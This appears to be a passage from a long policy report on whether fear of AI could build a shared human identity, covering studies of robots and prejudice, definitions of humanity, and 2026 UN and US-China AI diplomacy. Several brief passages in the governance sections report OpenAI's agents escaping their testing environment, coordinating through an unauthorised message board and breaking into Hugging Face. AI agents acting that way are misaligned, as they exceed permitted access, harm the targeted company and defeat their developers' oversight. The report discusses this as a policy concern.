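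The sixth study again found an overall effect. It had 607 participants, including many more Black and Hispanic Americans than a typical sample. Some participants read that robots might soon be marrying people, taking jobs and running for office. They felt closer to humanity than the others did, by 0.65 of a step on a scale of six pairs of overlapping circles, and rated outgroups 5.19 points out of 100 more favourably. The results were similar for White, Black and Hispanic participants. But the text also included an instruction to "consider how you might feel about other humans" as robots spread, which comes close to revealing the study's purpose.

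Jackson and colleagues estimated an average reduction in prejudice of about a quarter of a standard deviation across their studies. They registered their predictions in advance for three of the studies, which makes the result more credible. A small, immediate effect seems likely, but they didn't test whether it lasted beyond the session.

### People who understand AI

The robots in those studies were mostly imaginary. Wang and Peng (2023), in *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, asked Chinese adults about the AI they used. They distinguished "experience", which is using AI that is difficult to operate and requires some understanding, from "exposure", which is using AI that a beginner can manage.

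In their first survey, of 806 people, those with more experience identified more strongly with humanity relative to their nation (correlation 0.30). Exposure had no clear link with identification. In a later survey of 981 people, the link with experience was weaker but remained after the researchers controlled for education, age, foreign travel and other factors. People who agreed that AI would replace almost all jobs also identified more with humanity, as Jackson and colleagues would expect.

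Wang and Peng think that understanding AI leads people to see it as humanlike and close to human ability, and so to start treating it as an outgroup. Their surveys can't establish this, because they measured everything at one time and didn't change anyone's experience of AI. Many participants had studied AI, and people who choose a technical and very international field may already feel more connected to the rest of the world. The correlation was much stronger among Americans (0.71) than among Chinese participants (0.36), but that comparison covered only 177 people.

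These surveys date from 2020 and 2021, before the public could use ChatGPT. A person who asks a chatbot for recipes has plenty of exposure to AI in Wang and Peng's sense, but perhaps very little experience with it. If Wang and Peng are right, the spread of easy-to-use AI products will do little to strengthen people's identification with humanity.

### When fear of robots makes people less helpful

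Xu, Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In one experiment, they showed 400 participants a version of the news page from Jackson and colleagues' second study, adapted to make robots seem either more or less threatening. The more threatening version made participants less willing to help members of an outgroup but didn't change their willingness to help their own group.

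The two results may be compatible, because one concerns attitudes and the other willingness to help. Someone who says she wouldn't mind an immigrant as a neighbour may still be reluctant to give him time or money when she is worried about the future. In three of their other studies, Xu and colleagues found that collective anxiety, meaning worry about the future of one's group, accounted for the link between robot threat and unhelpfulness. They also tested behaviour in an experiment with 161 people. Those who had written about the threat from robots did less to help when given the chance to write letters of encouragement to people in need. An agreement to limit AI would require people to make sacrifices for foreigners, so a fall in willingness to help matters more to it than a small improvement in attitudes.

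Xu and colleagues also analysed two large Eurobarometer surveys, but the larger one is much weaker evidence than its size suggests. The analysis combines answers about robots from 27,901 people in 28 countries with a single score for each country, based on how much its people help and donate. Every French respondent received a score of 33, and every German a score of 45, whatever they had personally given. The analysis therefore shows only that people who fear robots are somewhat more common in countries where people give less. It can't show whether a person who fears robots gives less than her neighbour who doesn't.

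Wealth could explain much of that pattern, because people in richer countries give more and also tend to fear robots less. Xu and colleagues controlled for national income and inequality, and found that one extra point on their main measure of robot threat went with a giving score about half a point lower. That difference is tiny, given that countries' giving scores range from 16 in Lithuania to 53 in Ireland.

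Their other large survey, of 26,751 people in 27 countries, is more useful because it recorded each person's own support for humanitarian aid, and the researchers compared people within the same country. Those who felt more threatened by robots supported aid less, but one standard deviation more perceived threat went with only about 0.07 standard deviations less support. People who fear robots might also be warier of other things, including the cost of foreign aid.

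### Noticing robots, fearing them and losing work to them

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different experiences as the same. A participant who sees a robot in a photograph has only noticed it, which psychologists call salience, while one who reads that robots will take people's jobs has been told of a threat. A worker whose factory closes may lose her income without thinking about robots.

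| What people went through | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robots appeared beside humans | The imaginary treasurer's bonuses | A smaller gap between Black and White members |
| An article said robots were taking jobs | "Robots: Here to Stay?" | Slightly less prejudice than after the article about a fad |
| A news page presented robots as a threat | The adapted news page | Less willingness to help outgroup members |
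| Automation spread over decades | A comparison of 37 countries | A larger rise in prejudice where automation was faster |

Jackson and colleagues also reported a result that counts against their optimism. In data covering 42 years, the countries that automated fastest also saw larger increases in openly expressed prejudice, partly because of rising unemployment. These countries may differ from others in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that automation caused the increases, but it covers changes in people's lives that a ten-minute experiment can't reproduce.

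Jackson and colleagues suggest that panhumanism grows only if people see robots as a group of beings. A humanoid robot on a production line might seem like a member of such a group, whereas a self-checkout counter is just a cheaper way to run a shop. They also think people need to know that a machine took their job, because otherwise they may blame foreigners. AI could meet the first condition in some forms but not others, since a chatbot talks like a person while most people never see the software that screens insurance claims. AI seems less likely than factory robots to meet the second condition, because a young accountant who can't find a job may never learn whether AI, a weak economy or an office abroad was responsible.

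### Who gets the blame for automation

Voting patterns suggest that many people do blame someone else. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey and his colleagues found in 2018 that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher in parts of the United States where industry had adopted more robots. They estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if the use of robots hadn't grown in the years before the election. Their study compares areas, so it can't show that the voters who switched had lost work themselves.

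In 2019, Zhen Jie Im and his colleagues studied people in 11 West European countries. Those whose jobs were at greater risk of automation were more likely to vote for radical-right parties, particularly if they were just getting by on their income. These voters had not necessarily lost anything yet, but those just getting by had something to lose, which may explain why the risk affected them most.

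Radical-right parties campaign mainly against immigration, not machines. Using a 2016 American survey, the political scientist Nicole Wu found that workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to favour restrictions on immigration and to oppose free trade agreements, even after she controlled for the usual explanations for these attitudes. She argues that they blamed foreigners for harm that technology had done. This fits the suggestion by Jackson and colleagues that people need to know what caused their loss, though some of these workers may have opposed immigration for reasons unrelated to their jobs.

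Politicians also help decide who gets the blame. Jackson and colleagues cite the historian Jill Lepore, who noted that Trump often warned about immigration and never about automation's effect on jobs, while Barack Obama did the reverse. She thought people tended to fear either immigrants or robots but seldom both. Her view fits the small negative correlation in the first robot study, but Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz found in 2020 that people who were more concerned about automation felt more negatively about immigration.

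On balance, the evidence is worrying. The studies of automation at work outweigh the more reassuring robot experiments because they cover real choices made by large numbers of people, although most concern industrial robots and routine jobs. AI can also do the work of lawyers, programmers and managers, who have more political influence than factory workers and may be more willing to blame the technology for job losses. They could demand limits on AI without turning against immigrants, but they could equally demand that their government protect them from foreign competitors who use it.

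### Machines that seem to have feelings

An alien invader would be easy to tell apart from us, but companies often design AI products to seem human. *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025) describes five experiments by Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill in which humanlike machines made people see other people as less human.

In one study, 195 participants watched a video of a robot called Atlas either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind. They were also more willing to support harsh treatment of employees, such as replacing their hot meals with shakes or making them wear tracking devices. Kim and McGill think the participants had come to see the robot and people as more alike, which raised their view of the robot and lowered their view of people.

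In an experiment with 651 people, reading about a therapy program that responded to subtle emotions led participants to see people as less human. Reading about a powerful medical diagnosis program did not, so intelligence alone didn't have this effect. The change also affected small decisions. In another experiment, participants who had read about an emotionally skilled virtual assistant were less willing to donate a 25-cent bonus to a campaign for customer service workers' mental health.

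Wang and Peng propose nearly the opposite, that people who find AI more humanlike will identify more with humanity. Both could be right, because people can feel that they belong with other humans and still think less of them. But a shared identity would be less useful if it came with a lower opinion of the people who share it.

Kim and McGill also found that the effect reversed when they told participants that the robot had superhuman abilities, such as X-ray vision. Watching it dance then made people seem more human. The obviously different machine gave participants something to contrast themselves with, as Jackson and colleagues would predict. Today's AI systems could produce either effect, because they far exceed people at some tasks while companies train them to sound sympathetic. Which effect they produce may depend partly on product design, and a company that wants its users to feel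 comfortable has little reason to make its chatbot seem alien.

### Political camps form around AI

Early evidence from North America suggests that people are fitting AI into their existing differences, whereas Reagan expected an alien threat to make such differences disappear. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada by Sophie Borwein and her colleagues. They asked whether AI would help workers or replace them, and how it would affect prices and product quality. They then grouped respondents statistically by patterns in their answers and found four sets of beliefs.

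Respondents who expected AI to assist workers and give consumers cheaper and better products tended to favour retraining and other help for people who have to change jobs. Those who expected companies to replace workers to save money preferred policies to delay or stop job losses, such as strict regulation or bans on certain systems. These views aligned with people's existing political preferences. Borwein and colleagues warn that politicians could exploit the division, which would make it harder for a country to keep to an international agreement after a change of government.

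The survey asked about the economy, where AI produces winners and losers, not about losing control of AI. People who disagree about jobs might still agree that nobody should build a system that could escape its makers' control. The survey also covered only two similar countries at one point in time, so the pattern may differ elsewhere, and opinions may change as people use AI more.

Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered an experiment to test whether people's views of AI depend on which of their identities they have in mind. Some participants will reflect on their economic group, some on their cultural group and others on neither. All will then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different economic and social problems. With 600 participants, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations between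 two of these conditions, so it might miss an effect as small as the average one that Jackson and colleagues found. It also has no condition in which people reflect on being human.

A serious AI accident could still persuade people in both camps that they face the same danger. Reagan's aliens would have united people by arriving, but slowing AI means acting before the worst danger arrives, when many people still doubt it exists.

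## Whether any definition of being human could be accepted by all

People who agree that AI threatens everyone might still disagree about what everyone has in common. A shared identity needs content in which people recognise themselves. The main candidates are common descent, reason and agency (the capacity to think and act), feeling and bodily vulnerability, equal rights, and a shared fate. AI weakens some of these much more than others.

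### Descent from common ancestors

Defining human beings by their shared ancestry would leave out no living person. Biologists hold that all living people belong to one species and share ancestors. Jews, Christians and Muslims traditionally trace everyone back to Adam and Eve, so a person can reject evolution and still accept that all people are related. AI doesn't threaten this definition, since a machine that outperformed people at everything would still have no human ancestors. The talk that strengthened Americans' reported bond with humanity also relied on the idea of shared ancestry.

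Some people have denied that humans share an origin. Samuel Morton, a nineteenth-century American physician, argued that the races had separate origins, a claim that defenders of slavery welcomed and genetics has since refuted. A better objection is that ancestry doesn't explain why people matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that dignity depends on what we are and could become, not on "our pedigree or our causal origin".

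### Reason after capable machines

Aristotle and Kant both made reason central to their accounts of human beings, and the Universal Declaration mentions it in its first article. Even without the prejudice that Wynter describes, a definition based on the ability to reason leaves out newborn babies and people with severe dementia. Its defenders can reply that babies belong to a species whose members normally reason. But then babies count because of their species, so the definition again relies on descent.

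AI also challenges reason more than any other candidate. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes research by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, who tested how people respond to this challenge. They listed 20 human attributes, ten they thought AI shared, such as using logic and language, and ten they thought were distinctive to humans, such as feeling love and having a sense of humour. They first checked this division with 200 people, who rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, but only slightly more on the shared ones.

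About 800 other people then read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher but, to the researchers' surprise, did not rate the shared ones lower. In another experiment, simply telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin report four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants, all run before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

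In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, published in *BMC Psychology* in 2025, Chinese participants rated agency as less essential to humans after reading about highly capable robots. The first of the paper's three experiments had 240 participants. A third of them read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, a third read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner had very little, and the rest read nothing. They all then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 among those who had read about highly capable robots, 5.01 among those who had read nothing and 5.20 among those who had read about limited robots. The difference between the last two groups could easily be due to chance.

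A second experiment, with 350 people, added abilities related to experience, such as having desires and emotions. People who read about highly capable robots again rated agency lower, but they rated experience no differently. They were also more likely to agree that the boundary between humans and machines was blurring, which seemed to explain part of the difference in agency ratings. In a third experiment, 330 people read either that robots' behaviour was enough to show humanlike agency or that it wasn't, because robots work in fundamentally different ways from humans. Those who read that it was enough rated agency slightly lower.

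The wording of the question may explain much of this. Someone who learns that robots can plan has a reason to move towards the middle of a scale that compares humans with robots, even if she thinks planning matters as much to people as it ever did. Santoro and Monin asked only about humans and found no such fall. The researchers who ran the Chinese experiments instead suggest that the results differ because Santoro and Monin's shared attributes included abilities people had long associated with machines, such as doing computations. The third Chinese experiment also can't isolate the feeling of a blurred boundary, because its two texts made different claims about what robots can do.

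### Why the definition keeps changing

Despite their differences, both sets of experiments suggest that people give relatively more weight to whatever machines seem to lack. A definition of humanity based on those traits has to change whenever machines improve, even though humans have stayed the same. Someone who thought that language made us human would have needed a new definition once chatbots could hold a conversation. A shared identity defined this way would therefore be a poor basis for a long agreement on AI.

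Each time people redefine being human around what machines still lack, the new definition may also fit fewer people. Santoro and Monin's distinctive attributes include being spiritual and having a sense of humour. If people made these central because machines had acquired the others, an atheist or a very solemn person would start to seem less human. Groups that prize the remaining attributes could claim to be the most human, as research on ingroup projection would lead us to expect.

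Monin points out that people used to distinguish themselves from animals by language, reason and logic. If they now distinguish themselves from machines by feelings, they are relying on something they share with dogs. Santoro and Monin ask what will happen as machines acquire more of the attributes people consider distinctively human. People might keep finding new differences, or they might stop minding the similarities.

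### Feeling and bodily vulnerability

Most people don't think that machines have feelings. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated the minds of 26 AI systems and other entities, and thought ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. Public opinion could change, and it can't settle whether any AI system feels anything.

The legal theorist Martha Fineman argues that laws should start from the vulnerability everyone shares, because we all begin life helpless and can fall ill at any time. A definition of being human based on vulnerability would include the babies and dementia patients whom a definition based on reason leaves out. It would also include permanently unconscious people, who may feel nothing but whose bodies are still vulnerable. However, every other mammal is vulnerable too, and some disabled people would reject the definition because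 others have often treated them as nothing more than vulnerable.

AI could weaken emotion as a definition of being human even if no machine ever feels anything, because machines that seem emotional can make people seem less human, as in Kim and McGill's experiments. According to LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, people exposed to such AI were also less likely to avoid companies known for mistreating their employees. The body is a safer basis for a definition, since a chatbot can imitate sadness but has no body that needs food.

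### Dignity that doesn't depend on ability

The Catholic Church doesn't base human worth on ability, so its view of that worth doesn't depend on people outperforming machines. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI from two Vatican departments, describes each person as a single union of body and soul, whom God created in his image for relationships with him and with other people. It gives reason an important place, but defines it broadly enough to include loving and choosing, and treats it as part of human nature whether a person uses it well or badly. The note explicitly extends this view of human worth to unborn children, unconscious people and old people who are suffering.

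Better AI can't undermine this account of dignity. The Vatican calls AI "a tool, not a person" and holds that it can only simulate empathy, because emotions involve a person's body and whole way of relating to the world. Some of the note's other arguments are less secure. For example, the Vatican writes that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment, and anyone who based human dignity on that claim would have to keep checking whether it was still true.

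Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in May 2026 in *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), his first encyclical, or formal letter of papal teaching. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), he warns that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel that concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points. The comparison is awkward for anyone who wants a single human identity, because the builders of Babel in Genesis are one people with one language, and God responds to their project by scattering them.

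Many other believers think that human worth comes from God. Muslims, for example, can cite the Koran's statement that God has honoured the children of Adam. Atheists can't accept this reason. Most Buddhists can't either, because they deny that people have a permanent soul and believe that someone who is human in this life may be an animal in the next. Atheists and Buddhists may still agree that all people deserve respect, and the Vatican describes human rights as an important point of convergence.

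### People who want to change human nature

Transhumanists think people should be free to use technology to improve human nature, for example by living much longer or gaining more control over their moods. Bostrom calls beings who have changed enough "posthuman" and argues that they could have dignity in its two main senses. One is moral status, meaning a right to basic respect. The other is worthiness or excellence, which already varies greatly among people.

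The bioethicist Leon Kass objects that human nature is a special gift that deserves respect, and that trying to turn a man into more than a man might dehumanise him. Bostrom replies that nature's gifts include cancer and dementia, and that human nature includes a capacity for murder and torture. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama thinks that equality depends on something unique to human beings, which he calls "Factor X", and that denying it would be dangerous. Bostrom thinks Fukuyama fears that if enhanced people gained moral status, babies, disabled people or unenhanced people might lose some of theirs.

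Bostrom answers that Western societies have already extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white people, without taking it away from anyone else. But those people had much the same abilities as the men who had excluded them, whereas posthumans might be far more powerful than the ordinary humans they would have to treat as equals. He replies that laws already protect weaker people from stronger ones, and he expects a continuum of modified people rather than two hostile species. This reply is reasonable for modest enhancements but less convincing for much larger ones. Bostrom himself thinks anyone creating a being able to take over the world would have to ensure that it was humane.

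The Vatican and Bostrom both defend equal respect for people of unequal ability. The Vatican affirms the full dignity of unborn children and unconscious people, but Bostrom suggests that the status of fetuses, brain-dead people and patients with late-stage Alzheimer's disease should perhaps be a separate question. Transhumanists could accept a shared identity that allowed for change, but they would reject one that treated ageing and death as essential to being human.

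### AI systems that might deserve moral consideration

Bostrom also wants society to give moral recognition and legal rights to all who need them, whether they are "flesh or silicon". In a later essay, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that some AI systems might realistically be conscious in the near future, and that companies should prepare for this. They didn't claim that existing systems were conscious.

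People who hold this view have a reason to distrust an identity that defines humans against machines. If an AI system could suffer, its users might ignore the signs because they had learned to think of machines as the outgroup. Advocates of a shared human identity can answer that belonging to one group doesn't require indifference to outsiders, and that many people who care about humanity also care about animals. This answer works well if the identity is based on descent, but if it is based on the capacity to feel, an AI system that could feel would arguably belong to the group.

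The public doesn't seem to tie moral consideration closely to feeling. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, participants rated AI systems higher on deserving good treatment than on being able to feel. They also considered a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. The Vatican, by contrast, says people should never misrepresent AI as a person. Catholics and advocates of AI welfare could probably accept the same definition of being human only if it left the status of AI open, much as the drafters of the Universal Declaration left open where reason comes from.

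### Equal rights and a shared fate

A definition of human identity based on equal rights is about how people should be treated rather than what they are like, so it doesn't depend on what machines can do. If an AI system gained rights, people would keep theirs, although having rights would no longer be distinctively human. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights describes rights as beginning at birth, but many Catholics believe they begin earlier. Governments that put religious law or state sovereignty first reject some of the rights in the Declaration.

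AI could strengthen the idea of a shared fate, because it gives people everywhere a common danger. The anthropologist Montgomery, in *Humanity at scale*, predicts that living close to higher intelligences will change how people understand the species as a universal community, though this is an argument, not a finding. The idea of a shared fate leaves out people who expect to gain from AI while others lose. Anyone who doubts the danger would reject the idea, as might religious believers who care more about what happens to each soul after death. If the danger passed, the shared identity might fade too.

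### Three standards of acceptance

Whether any of these definitions is good enough depends on how much acceptance it needs. The most demanding standard requires everyone to endorse the definition as a true and important description of themselves, so a definition fails if even one person sincerely rejects it.

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a different standard for moral principles, that nobody could reasonably reject them. A definition of being human would meet this standard if nobody had a reasonable objection to it, however many people objected. A white supremacist who refuses to belong to the same group as Black people has no reasonable objection. But a woman with dementia has a reasonable objection to a definition based on reasoning that excludes her, even if she can't express it.

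The least demanding standard is that most people can tolerate the identity, even if they find it incomplete or disagree with the reasons for it. A minority may still have good grounds for objecting.

| Candidate | Would everyone endorse it? | Could anyone reasonably reject it? | Could most people live with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common descent | No | Not as a fact, but yes as the source of human worth | Yes |
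| Reason and agency | No | Yes, because it excludes some people | Probably, but less easily as AI improves |
| Feeling and bodily vulnerability | No | Not as a fact, but yes as something to preserve | Probably |
| Equal rights | No | Perhaps not, if the list is short | Yes |
| Shared fate | No | Yes, while the danger is in dispute | Only if most people come to fear the same thing |

These are judgements, since no one has surveyed people around the world about all five. Equal rights fit Scanlon's standard best because he designed it for principles about how people may treat one another. Others can reasonably demand that a person respect a stranger's rights, but not that she see being human as important to who she is. People will also disagree about which objections are reasonable. A liberal might say that Saudi Arabia had no good reason in 1948 to oppose the freedom to change one's religion,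 but its delegate presumably thought it did.

A definition that combines common descent with equal rights would probably work better than one based on either alone. Descent would determine who belongs without testing anyone's abilities, and rights would determine what they are owed. Catholics, Buddhists and transhumanists could each accept the definition for their own reasons, provided it didn't claim that only humans matter. Most people could accept it, and a great many already accept both parts. But advocates of a common identity wanted it to make people willing to give up a lot for strangers abroad, and accepting both parts hasn't done that.

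## Whether governments' international forums can keep pace with AI

Governments can discuss AI without agreeing on what a human being is, and in 2026 they discussed it often. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's annual debate that September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, only five delegations had mentioned it.

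Limiting AI is much harder than discussing it. A forum that could slow AI down would have to act in time, hear the countries affected, bind the companies that build frontier AI, understand the technology and detect cheating. No existing forum can do all of this, and the ones that include the most countries generally have the least power.

### What each forum can do

The General Assembly gives each of the UN's 193 member states one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same say as India. Its resolutions on AI are recommendations, which no government or company has to follow. It can also set up new bodies, and in September 2024 it adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital technology in which governments promised to create two bodies for AI.

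The first was the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve as individuals and don't represent their governments. They assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, but the Assembly told them not to prescribe policies and excluded military uses from their work. The second was the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Its two co-chairs write a non-binding summary of each meeting.

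Only the Security Council can make decisions that bind every country. A decision needs nine votes from its 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. When the five agree, the Council can move fast. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it required all countries to make financing terrorism a crime. In theory it could also require them to license large AI training runs, but the American and Chinese governments could each veto that. The veto doesn't cover procedure, so no permanent member can prevent the others from holding a meeting about AI.

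The AI summits take place outside the UN, the host decides whom to invite, and any commitments made there are voluntary. At the first, in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a statement that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. Later hosts gave more attention to investment and economic opportunity. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and China both endorsed the one in New Delhi a year later.

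Direct talks between the United States and China involve only two governments, but most of the companies building frontier AI are subject to the laws of one or the other. If the two governments agreed on a limit, they could each impose it by law at home, and the other 191 members of the UN would have no vote on it.

### Two years from a promise to a first meeting

| Date | What governments did | Months since the Compact |
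|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Adopted the Global Digital Compact | 0 |
| February 2025 | Met at the Paris AI summit | 5 |
| August 2025 | Agreed how the scientific panel and the Dialogue would work | 11 |
| February 2026 | Appointed the panel's members and met at the New Delhi summit | 17 |
| July 2026 | Held the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva | 22 |
| September 2026 | Discussed frontier AI in the Security Council; the United States and China agreed on an incident channel | 24 |
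| November 2026 | Split over a Russian draft on AI; Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen | 26 |
| May 2027 | Plan to hold the second Global Dialogue, in New York | 32 |

Ten days before governments adopted the Compact, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time governments agreed how the two new bodies would work. The first Dialogue ended on 7 July 2026, and less than a week later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

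Attackers work on an even shorter timescale. In late November, EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) also reported that Frederick Humphries, a Microsoft executive, had told the Security Council that the median time between the discovery of a security weakness and a working attack had fallen below 24 hours.

No meeting of governments can react within a day, but an international forum could agree in advance on what companies must do when an AI system escapes their control, and appoint inspectors who could act at once. Parliaments don't have to sit after every burglary, because they have already passed a law and given the police the power to enforce it. The timeline is worrying because after two years governments had not agreed on any such rule for AI or given anyone the power to enforce one.

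### Two days in Geneva

More than 3,000 people attended the Geneva Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, according to the CADE Project's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. They included delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and representatives of over 1,000 organisations. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told them that their societies were being experimented on "without a plan, and without consent", as quoted in the United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026).

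The Dialogue gave prominence to countries that rarely lead discussions of technology. Aneja and Gupta (2026) note in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that its co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia, and that more than half of the written suggestions submitted beforehand came from Asia and Africa. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, stayed away or played only a marginal part.

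The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence". The first is that AI has great promise but also wide-ranging implications, and that countries need the capacity to develop it as well as access to it. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation should increase. The third is that governments and companies must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life. The fourth is that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

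Hardly any government would object to these four points, partly because they don't say who should do what by when. None mentions how fast companies should develop AI or what to do if they lose control of it. The points are also the co-chairs' observations, not a text that 163 delegations negotiated, so a government that disagreed didn't need to contest the wording.

The summary was slow to appear. On 31 July, more than three weeks after the Dialogue, five civil society coalitions were still recommending what the summary should include, in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). The CADE Project later announced that the summary was "finally" available.

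The coalitions had asked for much more than the four areas cover. They wanted governments to take a precautionary approach to AI and to ban or suspend some uses, including mass biometric surveillance and systems that make it much easier to build biological or nuclear weapons. They also complained that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a role in Geneva and that governments had few direct exchanges with everyone else. They asked the organisers to help people from poorer countries obtain visas.

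Aneja and Gupta's more basic objection is that the UN treats access to AI as obviously good and lack of access as a deficit, without asking who profits when a risky technology spreads. They also say that the Dialogue and the panel seldom identified who was responsible for the harms they described, and that the Dialogue largely left out war and domestic surveillance. Many of these harms were already well documented, so another discussion of them would change little.

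Their first objection puts them at odds with many of the governments whose people they want to protect, because developing countries in these debates mostly ask for more AI. It isn't clear who speaks for a farmer in Bihar, the government that wants her to have an AI weather forecast or the researchers who doubt it will help her.

They also suggest that the Dialogue help governments write disclosure and purchasing rules. A government could then refuse to buy AI systems from companies that don't report accidents, without needing American or Chinese consent. Large buyers acting together might have influence. But this would work only for systems that companies want to sell, and a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally.

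### September in New York

The scientific panel published a brief on AI agents just before world leaders gathered at the UN in September. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it described how OpenAI's agents had escaped their testing environment, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and attacked Hugging Face. The panel produced the brief about two months after the attack, which is fast for a body whose members had been in place for only seven months. But OpenAI and outside investigators had already published their own accounts in August, so the brief mattered mostly because it gave governments an account from experts whom no AI company had chosen.

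In his last address to the Assembly, Guterres asked leaders to prepare for "the responsible pacing of AI". The Cyprus Mail reports that he also wanted the countries leading in AI to share information about new dangers, cooperate on testing and work towards a common framework for managing risk under independent oversight. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue these proposals.

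Donald Trump spoke less than an hour later. He rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence". According to Boston 25 News, he compared people who warn about AI with people who warn about climate change, and said both groups had predicted that everyone would die. The UN climate report he had in mind did not predict that.

Before the debate, leaders of more than 20 other countries, mostly European, called for mandatory safety measures for advanced AI, according to UNN's *World leaders want to strengthen oversight of AI* (2026). Neither the United States nor China supported the call. These leaders could impose many requirements on AI companies that sell in their countries, but few of those companies train their models there.

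Even the critics of the AI race wanted different things. Emmanuel Macron said France would compete in it, and proposed that countries pool their money to build an advanced open model so that none would become a "vassal" of a major power. In Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a few technology companies of racing without ethical limits and bypassing the UN and its panel. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, was more worried that the benefits would be shared unequally. A slowdown might please Lula, but it would delay the benefits Lee wants to share and be awkward for Macron, whose country is trying to catch up.

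The Security Council met on 23 September, with France in the chair. It had discussed AI since 2023, but this was its first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the risk that humans lose control of them. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face were listed as speakers. France argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI gives more people access to expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry that they could use to do harm.

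Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, answered that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). He said the opposing position served attempts by "some major powers" to keep their technological lead through monopoly. The meeting was a briefing, so members didn't have to vote. If they had voted on a binding limit, the United States would almost certainly have vetoed it.

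China's support for limits is hard to judge. Its government loses nothing by calling for limits as long as it can count on the United States to refuse them, and a slowdown by the leading country would help China catch up. China also declined to support the European call for mandatory measures. Still, control matters greatly to Chinese leaders, so they have their own reasons to fear an AI system that nobody controls.

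### Three summits between Trump and Xi

Xi Jinping skipped the General Assembly but met Trump in Washington the same week. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected the two governments to hold talks on AI by November. They also agreed to set up a channel to alert each other to AI incidents.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, explained the plan on 10 November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he says the two sides also expect to share their methods for testing advanced models before release. This could be useful even if they never agree on a limit, because a government can't enforce a safety standard without a reliable test. But it is still well short of inspection, because each side would describe how it tests models without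 letting the other check the results.

The channel is modest too. The American proposal, as the Cyprus Mail describes it, covered incidents that affect national security, so an AI agent's break-in at a private company might not qualify. Each government would also have to report its own side's failures to a rival, which could be embarrassing or reveal what its systems can do. The rival might also not answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

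Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies. Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI. He said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

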